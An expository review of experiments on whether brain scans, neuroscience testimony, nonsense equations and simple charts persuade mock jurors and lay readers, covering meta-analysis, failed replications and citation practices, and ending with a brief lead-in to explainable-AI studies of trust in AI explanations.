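In *Neuroimages as evidence in a mens rea defense* (2011), Schweitzer, Saks and colleagues ran four experiments with 1,476 people eligible for jury service. The defendant was charged with a violent crime, and his lawyer argued that a neurological defect had made him unable to form the intent the charge required. Some participants read no expert testimony on the brain, while others read a neuroscientist's testimony describing damage to the defendant's frontal lobe, with or without a brain scan.

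Adding a brain scan to neuroscience testimony did not reliably change verdicts, sentences or judgments of blame, either in the separate experiments or in the pooled data. Aono and colleagues also report that, in the pooled data, testimony with a scan reduced guilty verdicts by 12% compared with no neuroscience, while testimony alone had no reliable effect. This doesn't show that the scan itself reduced guilty verdicts, because verdicts did not reliably differ when the two kinds of testimony were compared directly.

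Schweitzer and Saks (2011) tested the insanity defence with 1,170 people. Some participants read testimony from a neurologist that damage to the defendant's frontal lobe could have made him lose control of his actions, and some of these also saw a brain scan. Those who saw the scan were more likely to find him insane or mentally ill than those who had only clinical psychology testimony or no expert. But *Neuroimagery and the Jury* (Ware, Jones and Schweitzer, 2014) reports that their verdicts did not differ from those of participants who had neuroscience testimony without the scan. The evidence seems to have worked by persuading people that the defendant had less control over what he did.

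Greene and Cahill (2012) asked 208 people whether a man who had murdered his cellmate should get the death penalty or life in prison. In every version of the case, an expert testified that the man had a psychosis. In some versions the expert added test results that suggested frontal brain damage, and in others the expert presented both the test results and brain scans. The prosecution's expert rated the man's future dangerousness as either low or high.

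None of this evidence changed the sentence for the low-risk defendant. When he was a high risk, participants were 12 times less likely to choose death if they had the test results, and 22 times less likely if they also saw the scans. The difference between those two groups was not reliable, even though the second ratio is nearly double the first. Each of the six versions of the case had only about 35 readers, so if one person in a group chose death, a second person doing so would roughly halve the ratio. The participants were all psychology undergraduates, and Discover's *Do Brain Scans Sway Juries?* raises the possibility that they were unusually resistant to brain scans or unusually impressed by psychological tests.

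A yes-or-no verdict is a blunt measure, so these studies could have missed a modest effect of the picture. Suppose half of jurors would convict without the picture and 45% would convict with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, an experiment would need

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.45 \times 0.55)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

people in each group, which is more than any of these experiments had in total. They make a large image effect on verdicts unlikely, but a change of mind in one juror out of twenty could have escaped them.

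### When the scan brings testimony with it

In Gurley and Marcus (2008), 394 participants judged a murder defendant diagnosed with either psychosis or psychopathy. Those who saw four scans showing damage to his prefrontal cortex were more likely to find him not guilty by reason of insanity.

But the experts who presented the scans always gave extra testimony too, explaining that such damage probably made it harder for the defendant to control his impulses. Participants who saw no scans didn't get this explanation, so the explanation may have persuaded the others, rather than the images. Schweitzer and Saks's results make this more plausible, because in their insanity case the testimony was about as effective without a scan as with one.

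In *The Influence of fMRI Lie Detection Evidence on Juror Decision Making* (2011), McCabe, Castel and Rhodes found that fMRI evidence could affect verdicts even without a brain image. Participants read about a criminal trial in which a lie-detection test indicated that the defendant was lying. They convicted him more often when the test used fMRI than when it used another technology, such as the polygraph. But when a lawyer questioned the validity of fMRI lie detection in cross-examination, guilty verdicts fell to the level among participants who read no lie-detection evidence.

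The participants in this study read only a written description of the test, so the study can't support the idea that brain images are inherently persuasive, although Ware and colleagues count it as support. It is better evidence that neuroscience described in words can influence people, and that a challenge can easily remove that influence.

Criticism did not reliably reduce agreement in the small 2008 experiment on the lie-detection article, although it seems to have done so in the later repeats. Cross-examination may be harder to ignore than a critical paragraph at the end of a news story, because jurors know they have to choose between two sides. But the evidence on cross-examination here comes from one experiment with a written case. In a real trial, the result would depend on whether the lawyer knew the method's weaknesses and how well the expert answered.

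### Two experts and one picture

In each of the studies of intent, insanity and the death penalty, only one side presented a brain scan. Schweitzer and colleagues found that a brain image was more persuasive when readers could compare it with a text without one. Jurors might make the same comparison in a trial with opposing experts.

Hafdahl tested this by having 408 people read about a man who had attacked his neighbour. The defence's expert said that fMRI showed reduced activity in the man's frontal lobe. In some versions, the prosecution's expert replied that another scan showed normal activity. When both experts testified, one presented a brain image and the other a graph.

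When only the defence had an expert, it made no difference whether he used an image or a graph. When both sides had one, participants favoured the side with the image. Their average rating of how much they wanted to punish the defendant, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.47 when the prosecution had the image and 3.70 when the defence had it. The difference is about half a standard deviation, which is large for this literature, but it combines the possible advantage to the prosecution with the possible advantage to the defence. Replacing one side's graph with an image when both sides have graphs could have about half that effect.

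Hafdahl tested six outcomes in this comparison, and only two reached significance. After a strict correction for six tests, the result for punishment would still be significant (p = 0.007), but the result for criminal responsibility would not (p = 0.029). Verdicts did not change, but almost 98% of these participants found the defendant guilty of something, so the image had little room to affect whether they convicted him.

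The second experiment, with 240 people, did not show the same pattern. In its mock case, a man sued a driver over a car accident that he said had left him with chronic pain. His expert claimed that an fMRI scan showed the pain. In some versions, the driver's expert called the same scan normal.

| Experts | Evidence | Found for the injured man |
|---|---|---|
| His expert only | Image | 84.0% |
| His expert only | Graph | 88.6% |
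| Both | He had the image, the driver had the graph | 64.8% |
| Both | He had the graph, the driver had the image | 71.1% |
| Both | Both had graphs | about 39% |

(The last figure follows from Hafdahl's published odds ratios.) The side with the image gained no advantage. The injured man did better if either side showed an image than if both showed graphs. Perhaps people took a brain with bright patches as a sign of pain, even when the expert who showed it denied that there was any. But Hafdahl made the comparison with the two graphs only after the planned tests had found no effect, and with a single expert the image did no better than the graph. The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

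Testimony from an opposing expert had a clearer effect. The injured man won over 80% of the time when only his expert testified, and much less often when the driver's expert disagreed. As in the lie-detection study, challenging the evidence seems to have had a larger effect than changing how an expert presented it.

### The pattern across courtroom studies

Aono and colleagues reviewed the experiments on criminal cases, leaving out studies of lie detection. They found no study in which adding a brain image to neuroscience testimony made mock jurors reliably more lenient. Besides the experiments on intent, insanity and the death penalty, their review includes two studies of prison sentences, with 758 and 896 participants. In the larger one, by LaDuke and colleagues (2018), participants watched the expert on video, which is closer to a real trial than reading a written summary.

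The review also includes a study by Baker and colleagues (2013), who tracked the eyes of 73 people as they looked at either a brain scan or a bar graph. People spent less time looking at the scan, but looking time did not predict their decisions. These results are some evidence against the idea that brain scans persuade jurors by holding their attention.

The main dispute is over *The impact of neuroimages in the sentencing phase of capital trials* (Saks, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2014), which reports two experiments with 825 and 882 people. Ware and colleagues report that adding a brain image made people less likely to sentence a psychopath to death, but not a defendant with schizophrenia. The 2019 review lists no effect of the image on death sentences. The review covers only the first experiment, which may explain the disagreement, but it could also have recorded the average over all diagnoses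 and missed an effect in one. Schweitzer worked on both the original study and Ware and colleagues' summary of it, so the review's conclusion that images never added anything is probably too strong.

Neuroscience testimony itself led to fewer death sentences for at least some defendants in all three studies of the death penalty, and to more insanity verdicts in both studies of the insanity defence. It seldom affected ordinary guilty verdicts or the length of prison sentences. Researchers don't know why, but jurors have more reason to consider a defendant's brain when deciding whether he was insane than when deciding whether he committed the crime.

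Brain damage may make a defendant seem less to blame, but it can also count against him by making him seem more likely to offend again. *The effect of neuroscientific evidence on sentencing depends on how one conceives of reasons for incarceration* (2022) gives its main finding in the title. Given the same scan, someone who thinks prison is for punishment could choose a shorter sentence, while someone who thinks it is for protecting the public could choose a longer one. The average effect across both groups could be close to zero even if the evidence influenced almost everybody.

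Outside the courtroom, pictures may also affect how people think about responsibility. Racine, Sattler and Escande (2017), in *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction*, gave 2,378 Germans a text about the neuroscience of addiction, a brain image, both or neither. Text and image together made people attribute less control to cocaine users, but the effect was modest, and factors such as participants' education and knowledge of neuroscience mattered more.

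### Hypothetical verdicts and relevant evidence

Participants in mock trials know that nobody will go to prison because of their answer. Most of them also decide alone, whereas real jurors discuss the evidence and might persuade each other to trust or distrust a scan.

Real cases avoid these problems, but they don't show what sentence the same judge would have given without the brain scan. Alimardani (2023) examined 331 sentencing decisions in New South Wales to see how neuroscience contributed to them. The Death Penalty Information Center, in *Academic Chapter Examines the Use of Neuroscience Evidence in Brain Injury Cases*, reports that in an Australian study of sentencing from the same year, such evidence more often led to leniency (85%). But defence lawyers choose when to present a scan, presumably when they expect it to help.

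It is also hard to say when a juror has given neuroscience too much weight. Damage to a defendant's frontal lobe may be a good reason to think he had less control over his actions, whereas an irrelevant sentence about the frontal lobe should not make a circular explanation more satisfying. In an experiment that Aono and colleagues describe, 330 people acted as judges in a sexual assault case. They gave shorter sentences when neurologists had found a large tumour in the defendant's brain than when psychologists had diagnosed an impulse control disorder. Their beliefs about his responsibility and self-control accounted for the whole difference in sentences. They may have been right to treat a tumour as a better excuse, so the result doesn't show that neuroscience misled them.

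Some experts doubt that scans deserve much weight in real insanity cases. Jagwire's *Brain imaging provides little insight in insanity evaluation* reports that the psychologist Michael Vitacco and his colleagues found no published study in which brain imaging added to a thorough clinical evaluation. But mock jurors have only the case summary. If it includes undisputed expert testimony that brain damage could have made the defendant lose control, they can reasonably believe it.

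Comparing the same testimony with and without a picture avoids most of this difficulty, because the expert has already described the damage. But a scan may still show how extensive the damage is, or help reassure jurors that it exists. Researchers could test for undue influence more directly by showing some participants a scan without the damage the expert describes. If that scan changed verdicts as much as one that shows the damage, jurors would be responding to the presence of a brain picture rather than its content.

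## Reviews of the whole literature

In *Making Sense of Research on the Neuroimage Bias*, Baker, Ware and colleagues (2017) report that early studies found a bias from brain images, a second wave repeatedly found none, and the newest studies found one again under certain circumstances. Baker and two of her co-authors had run some of these experiments.

Results can vary like this even if readers respond to pictures in the same way throughout. Experiments of ordinary size will sometimes detect a small effect and sometimes miss it, and anyone who later looks for differences between the experiments that detected it and those that missed it will probably find some. A meta-analysis reduces this problem by averaging effect sizes instead of counting how many experiments reached significance.

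### How a random-effects meta-analysis works

The experiments on neuroscience and persuasion used different texts, pictures and questions, so there is no reason to expect the same true effect in all of them. A random-effects meta-analysis allows for this. It treats the effect observed in experiment *i* as a sum of three parts:

$$y_i = \mu + u_i + e_i$$

Here μ is the average true effect across all such experiments, *u* is how far this experiment's true effect lies from that average, and *e* is the error from testing a limited number of people. The standard deviation of the true effects is τ (tau). If τ is zero, every experiment has the same true effect and the results differ only by chance. Heterogeneity means that τ is greater than zero.

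Each experiment then counts towards the average in proportion to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{v_i + \tau^2}$$

where *v* is the square of its standard error. For example, Michael and colleagues ran one test of the lie-detection picture with 529 people and another with 68. If τ were zero, the larger experiment would count about 11 times as much as the smaller one. They estimated τ at 0.07 points, and with that value it counts only about four times as much. This makes sense because a huge experiment measures the effect of its own materials very precisely, but says little about how well other materials would work.

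### The average effect

The largest meta-analysis of this literature appeared as a preprint, *Neuroscience Explanations Really Do Satisfy (NERDS)* (Bennett and McLaughlin, 2023), and then in a journal in 2024. The preprint pooled 60 experiments from 28 publications, with 13,088 participants. (Väth and colleagues give the number as 13,800, which may be a slip.) Bennett and McLaughlin looked for every study that compared neuroscience with other information and measured people's ratings or judgments, including verdicts in mock trials. The analysis covers laypeople, not experts.

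The average effect was a Hedges' *g* of 0.25 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.31), which is small by the usual convention. Hedges' *g* is *d* with a slight correction for small samples.

The experiments had about 218 participants on average. An experiment of that size with two equal groups has only about a 45% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25. More than half of such experiments would therefore fail to detect the effect even if it were exactly 0.25 every time, which helps to explain why the literature looked so contradictory.

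But chance was not the only reason the results differed. Bennett and McLaughlin report an *I*² of 87.2%, which means that about 87% of the variation among the observed effects was more than chance error would produce. That percentage does not tell us how far apart the true effects are, since it also depends on how precise the experiments were. The prediction interval is more useful here. It estimates where the true effect of a new, similar experiment would probably fall, and it ran from −0.22 to 0.72. One can work backwards from it to τ:

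$$0.25 \pm 2\sqrt{\tau^2 + 0.033^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tau \approx 0.23$$

The 0.033 is the standard error of the average, calculated from the confidence interval. The standard deviation of the true effects is therefore nearly as large as their average. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one experiment in seven has a true effect below zero, meaning that the neuroscience makes people rate the material lower.

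The results of the ten repeats of the lie-detection article varied less. Their τ is about 0.12 in standardised units, compared with 0.23 for the whole literature, and could well be zero. Participants in all ten experiments read nearly the same article and answered the same question, which suggests that much of the disagreement in the literature comes from differences in what researchers showed people and what they asked. The comparison is uncertain, though, because the upper limit for the repeats' τ is close to 0.23.

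The average of 0.25 combines responses to irrelevant sentences with responses to courtroom testimony that jurors may have had good reason to believe, so it also doesn't measure how much neuroscience misleads people.

### Unpublished results

Publication bias occurs when experiments that find an effect are more likely to be published than those that don't. Meta-analysts usually look for it by comparing small experiments with large ones. The results of small experiments vary widely around the true effect, so some should be well above it and others well below. If the low results weren't published, the published small experiments will have larger effects, on average, than the large ones.

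Bennett and McLaughlin found evidence of publication bias, so the true average is probably lower than 0.25. Both famous effects reported in 2008 were also smaller when others repeated the experiments.

It is hard to tell how much lower the average should be, because small experiments in this literature could have larger effects even if researchers had published everything. Several of the experiments on text used around a hundred students, who each rated many explanations, and found large effects. Some of the mock trials used more than 800 people and found little change in verdicts or sentences. In a test that compares small experiments with large ones, this difference in method could look like a sign of missing studies.

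### Where the effect was stronger

After removing outliers, Bennett and McLaughlin compared groups of experiments, including two comparisons they had planned in advance. Text had a stronger average effect than brain images, and within-subjects experiments had significantly stronger effects than between-subjects ones.

They had not planned to compare kinds of question, and they describe the result as a lucky find. Effects were stronger when people rated their satisfaction or their own understanding than when they gave a verdict or judged how convincing something was. This finding needs more caution because researchers who can divide 60 experiments in many ways are likely to find a difference somewhere. The experiments in which neuroscience text or brain images made people feel they understood more agree with it, but those experiments are probably among the 60, so they can't confirm it independently.

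All of these comparisons are correlational. Each experimenter randomly assigned people to see neuroscience or not, but nobody randomly assigned experiments to use text or pictures. Text experiments mostly asked how satisfying an explanation was. Picture experiments mostly asked about credibility, agreement or guilt. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that text and pictures work equally well, and that either has an effect of 0.4 on satisfaction and 0.1 on agreement. If 80% of text experiments and 20% of picture experiments ask about satisfaction, the averages will be

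$$\text{text: } 0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.34$$

$$\text{pictures: } 0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.16$$

Text would seem twice as persuasive as pictures, although it isn't persuasive at all beyond what pictures achieve.

The text and picture experiments had different starting points too, because the lie-detection article was already about the brain before anyone added a picture. Michael and colleagues also point out that the 2008 text experiment, unlike the picture experiments, varied the quality of the explanations.

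When Fernandez-Duque and colleagues had the same students rate the same kind of explanation, neuroscience text raised satisfaction much more than a brain image did. So the advantage of text is probably not due only to the question participants were asked, at least when the image is added to the text. The question seems to matter too, since Ikeda and colleagues found that brain images raised people's sense of understanding, although images rarely changed agreement.

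There is less evidence on whether study design matters, but the fifth experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues is consistent with the idea that people respond more when they can compare. If so, the overall average effect may be larger than the effect in ordinary reading.

In *Neuroscience explanations really do satisfy*, a short summary for a general audience, Bennett and McLaughlin (2023) add that the neuroscience did not lead to "objective changes in understanding". People felt more satisfied and better informed without having learned more. Most of the experiments described so far did not test what people had learned, so the evidence for this comes from far fewer than 60 experiments.

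The preprint attributes the heterogeneity more to the materials and outcomes than to characteristics of the participants, such as dualist beliefs. This need not conflict with the later online study by Väth and colleagues, in which the text effect faded with expertise, because a meta-analysis of laypeople leaves out most of the range of expertise. Even if it had included experts, averages for whole experiments can hide large differences between participants.

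### What other researchers made of the 2008 pictures

The meta-analysis came 15 years after the original experiments, and by then many researchers had treated the persuasive power of brain images as settled. Michael and colleagues reported that, by November 2012, other papers were citing McCabe and Castel nearly 40 times a year. McCabe and Castel had claimed only that the images account for "part of the fascination, and the credibility" of brain-imaging research.

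Other papers went much further. Michael and colleagues quote one from a medical journal, which stated that brain images "can be extremely misleading". A paper in an education journal reported that they make "both educators and scientists" more likely to believe a statement, although McCabe and Castel had tested only students. Another, in a journal of forensic psychiatry, cited the work in a warning that neuroscience could prejudice decisions about criminal responsibility and sentencing, although no one in the 2008 experiments had made such a decision. These papers appeared before the failed replications showed how small the effect was, but it was already possible to check who had taken part in the experiments and what they had measured.

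Farah and Hook (2013), in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, add that people also cited the other 2008 paper, by Weisberg and colleagues, as evidence about brain images, although its participants saw none. People had cited the two papers hundreds of times in total as proof that brain images overwhelm our judgment. Yet Farah and Hook knew of only one later published study that reported any effect of brain images on scientific credibility, Keehner and colleagues' comparison of image formats.

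### Why the belief lasted

Farah and Hook suggest several reasons why the idea survived on so little evidence, including concern about funding. Many psychologists worried that brain imaging was taking money from research on behaviour, and the idea that the pictures were seductive offered an explanation. Farah and Hook agree that behavioural research is underfunded but doubt that the pictures are to blame. In their own largest experiment, brain scans had no reliable effect on support for funding, but the participants were not on grant committees, so the result is weak evidence about how agencies spend money.

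The idea that brain images are persuasive was also plausible, because the images are attractive and come from advanced machines. Readers may therefore not have looked closely at experiments that seemed to confirm it. Farah and Hook quote Neuroskeptic on "the allure of that which confirms what we already thought we knew".

The idea that brain pictures make explanations more convincing was plausible for better reasons too. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* (2020) describes an effect called truthiness, in which a picture makes a statement seem truer without providing any evidence for it. For example, people were more likely to believe that macadamia nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches when they saw a picture of macadamia nuts. Several experiments have reproduced this effect. Eryn Newman and Maryanne Garry worked on the original truthiness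 research, so they had good reason to expect a brain picture to work, but they were among the researchers who found that it had little or no effect.

Farah and Hook also suggested that publication bias kept negative results out of sight. They had no direct evidence of this in 2013, but the meta-analysis later gave it some support. Journals may not be the only cause, since researchers who trust a famous finding will tend to blame their own materials first when they can't reproduce it, and some may give up before they have anything to publish. According to ASU News' *Researchers show brain neuroimages have lost 'wow factor'*, Nicholas Schweitzer began to wonder whether the effect was real only after repeatedly failing to find it, and then went back to test the original work.

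### Citations after the failed repeats

Failed replications generally do little to change how often people cite a study. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* follows 98 articles from selective psychology journals, all published in 2008, which other researchers tried to replicate in a project published in 2015. A failed replication reduced later citations by only 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, and the reduction was not significantly different from zero. Fewer than 3% of the papers that cited an original study also cited its replication.

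Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, looked at economics and general science journals as well as psychology. Only 12% of the citations that came after a failed replication acknowledged the failure. Some of the citing papers may have been written before the replication was widely known. But Hardwicke and colleagues (2021) studied four cases in psychology where the replication strongly contradicted the original, and found that even this did not necessarily lead to a correction. Of the papers that cited the replication and still cited the original favourably, only about half explained why.

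Later publications have treated the brain-image paper in different ways. *There's more to the multimedia effect than meets the eye* (2017), a study of graphs in problem-solving, called its results "in line with" McCabe and Castel's. *Debunking health myths on the internet* (2022) cites them for the claim that scientific images are persuasive. *The attributes of the images representing the SARS-CoV-2 coronavirus affect people's perception* (2021) presents it as established that brain images have "a highly persuasive power". But the 2020 paper on social media posts cites both the original experiments and the failed replications, and Lumen Learning now uses the two to teach psychology students about replication. These few examples can't show which practice is more common, but they do show that the stronger claim was still being repeated eight years after the failed replications.

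Some sceptics have also overreached. Racine and colleagues raised the possibility that neither neuroscience language nor brain images have the effects people claim, and wrote that the research seemed to point that way. But nearly all the studies they cited were about images. Farah and Hook had complained of the reverse mistake, in which people cited an experiment on text as proof that pictures are persuasive.

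## Experiments with formulas, charts and a sham brain scanner

If a picture of a neural network makes a weak claim more convincing, the cause must be something it shares with other scientific-looking material, not special credit that readers give to the brain. Psychologists have tested a few such additions, including equations, bar charts and a sham brain scanner built around an old hair dryer, but in far fewer experiments than they have run on neuroscience language and brain images.

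### A meaningless equation

Kimmo Eriksson moved from pure mathematics to social science and came to suspect that his new colleagues were too much in awe of mathematics. He tested this in *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) with 200 American adults, recruited on Mechanical Turk, who reported having a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each person rated the quality of two research abstracts from 0 to 100, one about how foragers in the Torres Strait share food and the other about how a criminal record affects black and white job seekers.

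Eriksson randomly chose one of the two abstracts and added a sentence to the end. The sentence contained an equation for a mathematical model of "sequential effects", which he had taken from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything else that the symbols could stand for.

On average, people rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the other one. Half of them saw the equation in the foraging abstract and half in the other, so a general preference for one topic can't explain the difference. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 59% of people would prefer the abstract with the equation. The result depended heavily on their field (the intervals here follow from the published averages and standard deviations):

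| Field of degree | People | Advantage of the abstract with the equation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 (−6 to 3) |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 (−6 to 12) |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 (2 to 11) |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 (5 to 22) |
| All | 200 | 4.7 (2 to 8) |

The nonsense formula swayed people who had read over 100 research reports at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100. Mathematical training may have helped, since it lets a reader see that the symbols refer to nothing, but Eriksson points out that people in different fields also differ in other ways. Even the group with technical degrees didn't clearly rate the abstract lower for containing nonsense.

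It is less certain that the symbols themselves impressed people, because the added sentence also said that the researchers had developed a model. Someone who can't follow an equation might reasonably assume that it belongs there and give the researchers credit for it. Eriksson didn't test a version that mentioned the model without the equation, or one with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. There also seems to be no published replication, so the evidence for the nonsense maths effect comes from one experiment.

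### A chart with two bars

Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported in 2014 that even a trivial chart makes a claim more persuasive. Tal describes their experiments in *Looks like science must be true* (The Jury Expert, 2015). In the first, 61 Mechanical Turk workers read that a new drug had cut the occurrence of the common cold from 87% to 47% in a company's trials. Half also saw a chart with one bar for each percentage.

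People who saw the chart rated the drug's effectiveness at 6.83 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 6.12 for those who read only the text (p = 0.04). Of the 29 people who saw the chart, 28 said the drug would reduce illness, compared with 21 of the 31 who did not see it.

The second experiment, with 56 Cornell students, described a smaller fall in illness, from 83% to 63%. Students without a chart read an extra sentence that repeated the two numbers, so both groups saw them twice. Belief in the drug averaged 5.75 with a chart and 4.66 without one (p = 0.006). The chart had a larger effect on students who agreed more strongly with "I believe in science". Tal and Wansink concluded that charts persuade because people associate them with science.

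In a third experiment, 57 visitors to a shopping mall read about an anti-inflammatory drug. Those who also saw its chemical formula expected it to work for 5.9 hours, against 3.8 hours for the others, according to FoodNavigator's *Blinded by science?* (2014). Most people can't tell from a formula how long a drug lasts, so this was a cleaner test of irrelevant information than the charts, but the result was at the threshold of significance (p = 0.05).

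All three experiments reached significance despite being small. Even if each true effect were half a standard deviation, each experiment would have had slightly less than a 50% chance of reaching significance, and all three would have done so only about one time in ten. Tal mentions another study, with 111 people, in which a chart raised ratings by a point or more. Either the true effects are large or the published results exaggerate them.

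### The standing of the chart paper

Another reason for caution is that Cornell later found Wansink had committed misconduct, including "misreporting of research data" and "problematic statistical techniques" (Retraction Watch, *Cornell finds that food marketing researcher Brian Wansink committed misconduct*). He had 13 retractions by September 2018, according to Yeager's *JAMA Journals Retract Six Papers by Cornell Researcher*. Tal co-authored three of the six papers that the JAMA journals retracted, which are listed in Retraction Watch's *JAMA warns readers about all of Brian Wansink’s papers in its journals* (2018).

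The journal had not retracted the chart paper when Discover asked Tal about it for *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions* (2018). Tal said that he had designed, run and analysed the study himself to test a specific hypothesis, and that another researcher had reanalysed one of the datasets and found the same results. A reanalysis can catch calculation errors but can't show whether the effect would recur with new participants.

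### Four repeats with a test of understanding

By then two data visualisation researchers, Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), had already tried in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* They expected the chart to persuade people again, but suspected that it did so by helping them understand the numbers. A chart can be easier to use than a sentence containing the same information. If the chart gave people a better idea of how well the drug worked, they might have had good reason to change their minds.

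Tal and Wansink had tried to rule this out. About half an hour after the students rated the drug, the researchers asked them by what percentage it had reduced illness, and those who had seen a chart did no better. Dragicevic and Jansen object that this tests memory for a single number, which a student could recall without understanding what it meant. The test was also very imprecise, since the interval for the difference in correct answers ran from 17 percentage points in favour of the text to 30 in favour of the chart.

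They wrote a different question. Participants had to imagine 20 people who would all catch a cold without the drug, and estimate how many would still catch one with it. For a fall from 87% to 47%, the answer is

$$20 \times \frac{47}{87} \approx 11$$

and for a fall from 83% to 63% it is about 15. The researchers measured how far each answer *a* was from the truth in log-odds. For the first pair of numbers, this gives

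$$\text{error} = \left|\ln\frac{a}{20-a} - \ln\frac{47}{40}\right|$$

so an answer of 11 has an error of 0.04 and an answer of 5 has an error of 1.26.

They ran four between-subjects experiments with 623 people in all. The first repeated Tal and Wansink's first experiment and the others repeated the second. In the last column, a number below 1 means that people with the chart made smaller errors:

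| Experiment | People | Recruited through | Effect of chart on belief in the drug | Error with chart ÷ error without (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 | CrowdFlower, 32 countries | No clear effect | 0.65 (0.44 to 0.98) |
| 2 | 164 | CrowdFlower | No clear effect | 0.91 (0.63 to 1.35) |
| 3 | 176 | CrowdFlower | No clear effect | 0.78 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| 4 | 160 | Mechanical Turk, US only | Lower with chart | 0.97 (0.69 to 1.42) |

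The chart didn't make the drug more convincing in any of the four experiments, and in the last it made people more sceptical. When the researchers combined the results, they found that the chart had probably improved understanding slightly and had very likely reduced belief in the drug. Much of the evidence about understanding comes from the first experiment, where the text spelled out every number in words ("eighty seven"), so people without the chart saw no numerals. The benefit may be smaller when the text uses numerals, as it normally would.

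Better understanding did not lead to more belief, even in the first experiment. People without the chart guessed both too high and too low, so their average answer (9.2) was almost the same as that of people with the chart (9.1). The chart seems to have made individual guesses more accurate without making the drug look better or worse overall.

The results differ most from the original study in the groups that saw no chart. In the first repeat, 90% of them said the drug would reduce illness, compared with 68% in 2014. In the second repeat, their average belief was 6.5, compared with 4.7 in the original. That is higher than even the average among the original students who saw a chart. Dragicevic and Jansen have no explanation. Nationality seems an unlikely cause, because the fourth experiment used American Mechanical Turk workers, as the first original one had. Perhaps the 2014 groups that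 saw no chart happened to contain unusually sceptical people, which can easily happen in groups of 20 or 30.

The fourth experiment also counts against Tal and Wansink's theory of why charts persuade. People who believed more strongly in science also believed more strongly in the drug, but this link was about as strong without the chart as with it. FORRT's database entry for the original paper, *Blinded with science*, lists these experiments as the only replication.

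Dragicevic and Jansen propose a rule for future studies. If a chart's standardised effect on belief is much larger than its effect on understanding, some of the persuasion probably came from the chart's appearance. The rule is useful because it applies even when the chart adds information, but a reader's belief can reasonably change much more than their understanding. Someone who misread a drug's 40-point reduction in illness as a 4-point reduction should think much better of the drug after correcting that one mistake. It would be safer to check whether belief also rises among people whose understanding was already correct.

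### The hair-dryer scanner

In *Empirical neuroenchantment* (2014), Ali, Lifshitz and Raz of McGill University tested what people would believe about a brain-imaging machine in front of them. They built a rickety "scanner" from discarded medical parts and the dome of a salon hair dryer, and told 58 undergraduates that it could read minds. Each student thought of a two-digit number, a three-digit number, a colour and a country, wrote them down and pocketed the paper. They then sat under the dome while a screen showed rotating slices of a brain. At the end, the computer displayed the student's answers, which the experimenter had secretly obtained with a magician's technique.

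On a scale from 0 to 6, 76% of the students rated the setup's believability 4 or higher. The group included 26 students from an advanced course on the strengths and weaknesses of brain imaging. Their professor, Raz, a former stage mentalist, had taught them that this kind of mind-reading was impossible and tested them on it in the final exam. About 65% of them still believed in it, which implies that about 84% of the other 32 students did.

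Ali and colleagues concluded that the scanner "clouded critical judgment". But every student encountered the scanner, so nobody knows how many would have believed a mind-reading demonstration without one. Stage magicians persuade audiences without any equipment. Researchers in a university laboratory also assured the students that the technology was real, and Ali and colleagues accept that they can't separate the influence of brain imaging from that of experts in a laboratory.

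The researchers compared students' answers before and after the computer revealed the numbers they had written. Afterwards, the students thought it more likely that the machine could work out even more complex thoughts, which suggests that the successful demonstration changed their minds. Their reaction was sensible, because a random guess would get both numbers right only once in 81,000 attempts if all numbers were equally likely. Their mistake was to overlook the possibility of a trick, which is different from being swayed by neuroscience.

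The comparison between the two groups of students is also hard to interpret. Those on the imaging course were reliably more sceptical, but they had chosen the course rather than being randomly assigned to it. They also knew that their professor used to perform mind-reading tricks, which might have made them suspicious regardless of what they had learned about the brain.

Two more groups would have made the experiment far more informative. One could have seen the same trick done with a machine unrelated to the brain, such as a supposed handwriting analyser. If fewer people believed in that machine, the difference would measure the appeal of brain imaging. The other group could have used the scanner without any reveal, to show how much the equipment persuades people before it appears to have worked.

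### Repeating the text or adding to it

Early studies reported that plain charts persuade readers, but larger experiments found no such effect, much as happened with brain images. Additions in words or symbols seem more persuasive, but most of the good evidence for this comes from adding sentences about the brain to explanations in psychology. The equation and the chemical formula each have the support of only one experiment, which is less than the bar chart had before anyone outside Tal and Wansink's laboratory tested it. Irrelevant information from other sciences also seemed to make explanations more satisfying, but Wilson and colleagues failed to reproduce that effect.

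The Jury Expert describes experiments from 2004 in which Haard, Slater and Long advertised unproven supplements such as shark cartilage. People found the descriptions more convincing when they contained terms like "angiogenesis inhibitor". But that term means a substance that stops new blood vessels from growing, so a reader who understands it learns how the product is supposed to work. The participants couldn't understand the terms, though they may have guessed that there was a mechanism behind them.

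The results may depend more on whether the added material was new than on whether it was verbal or visual. The bar chart showed two percentages that people had just read, and the brain image in the lie-detection article mostly repeated the text. The sentence about the frontal lobe, the equation and the jargon all introduced something new, even if it was irrelevant or meaningless. Readers may give credit for what looks like additional evidence and ignore repetition in any form.

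None of these experiments varied the format of the added material separately from whether it gave new information. Researchers could do so by adding a sentence or a chart to the drug story, and having each either repeat the trial result or present new but irrelevant data, such as how the drug's molecules absorb light. If novelty is what matters, the irrelevant chart should raise belief about as much as the irrelevant sentence. A chart with new data would also be more like a picture of a neural network, which usually shows something that the text beside it does not.

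## Experiments on how people judge explanations of AI systems

Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable, have run many experiments with explanations that do tell readers something new. Participants usually see a question, an AI system's answer and an explanation, such as a heat map or a paragraph of text. They decide whether to accept the answer, and often rate how much they trust the system or how well they understand it.

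A rise in trust can be reasonable, as it can when a brain image adds relevant information. It is more worrying if people accept more wrong answers, or feel they understand a system when a test shows they don't.

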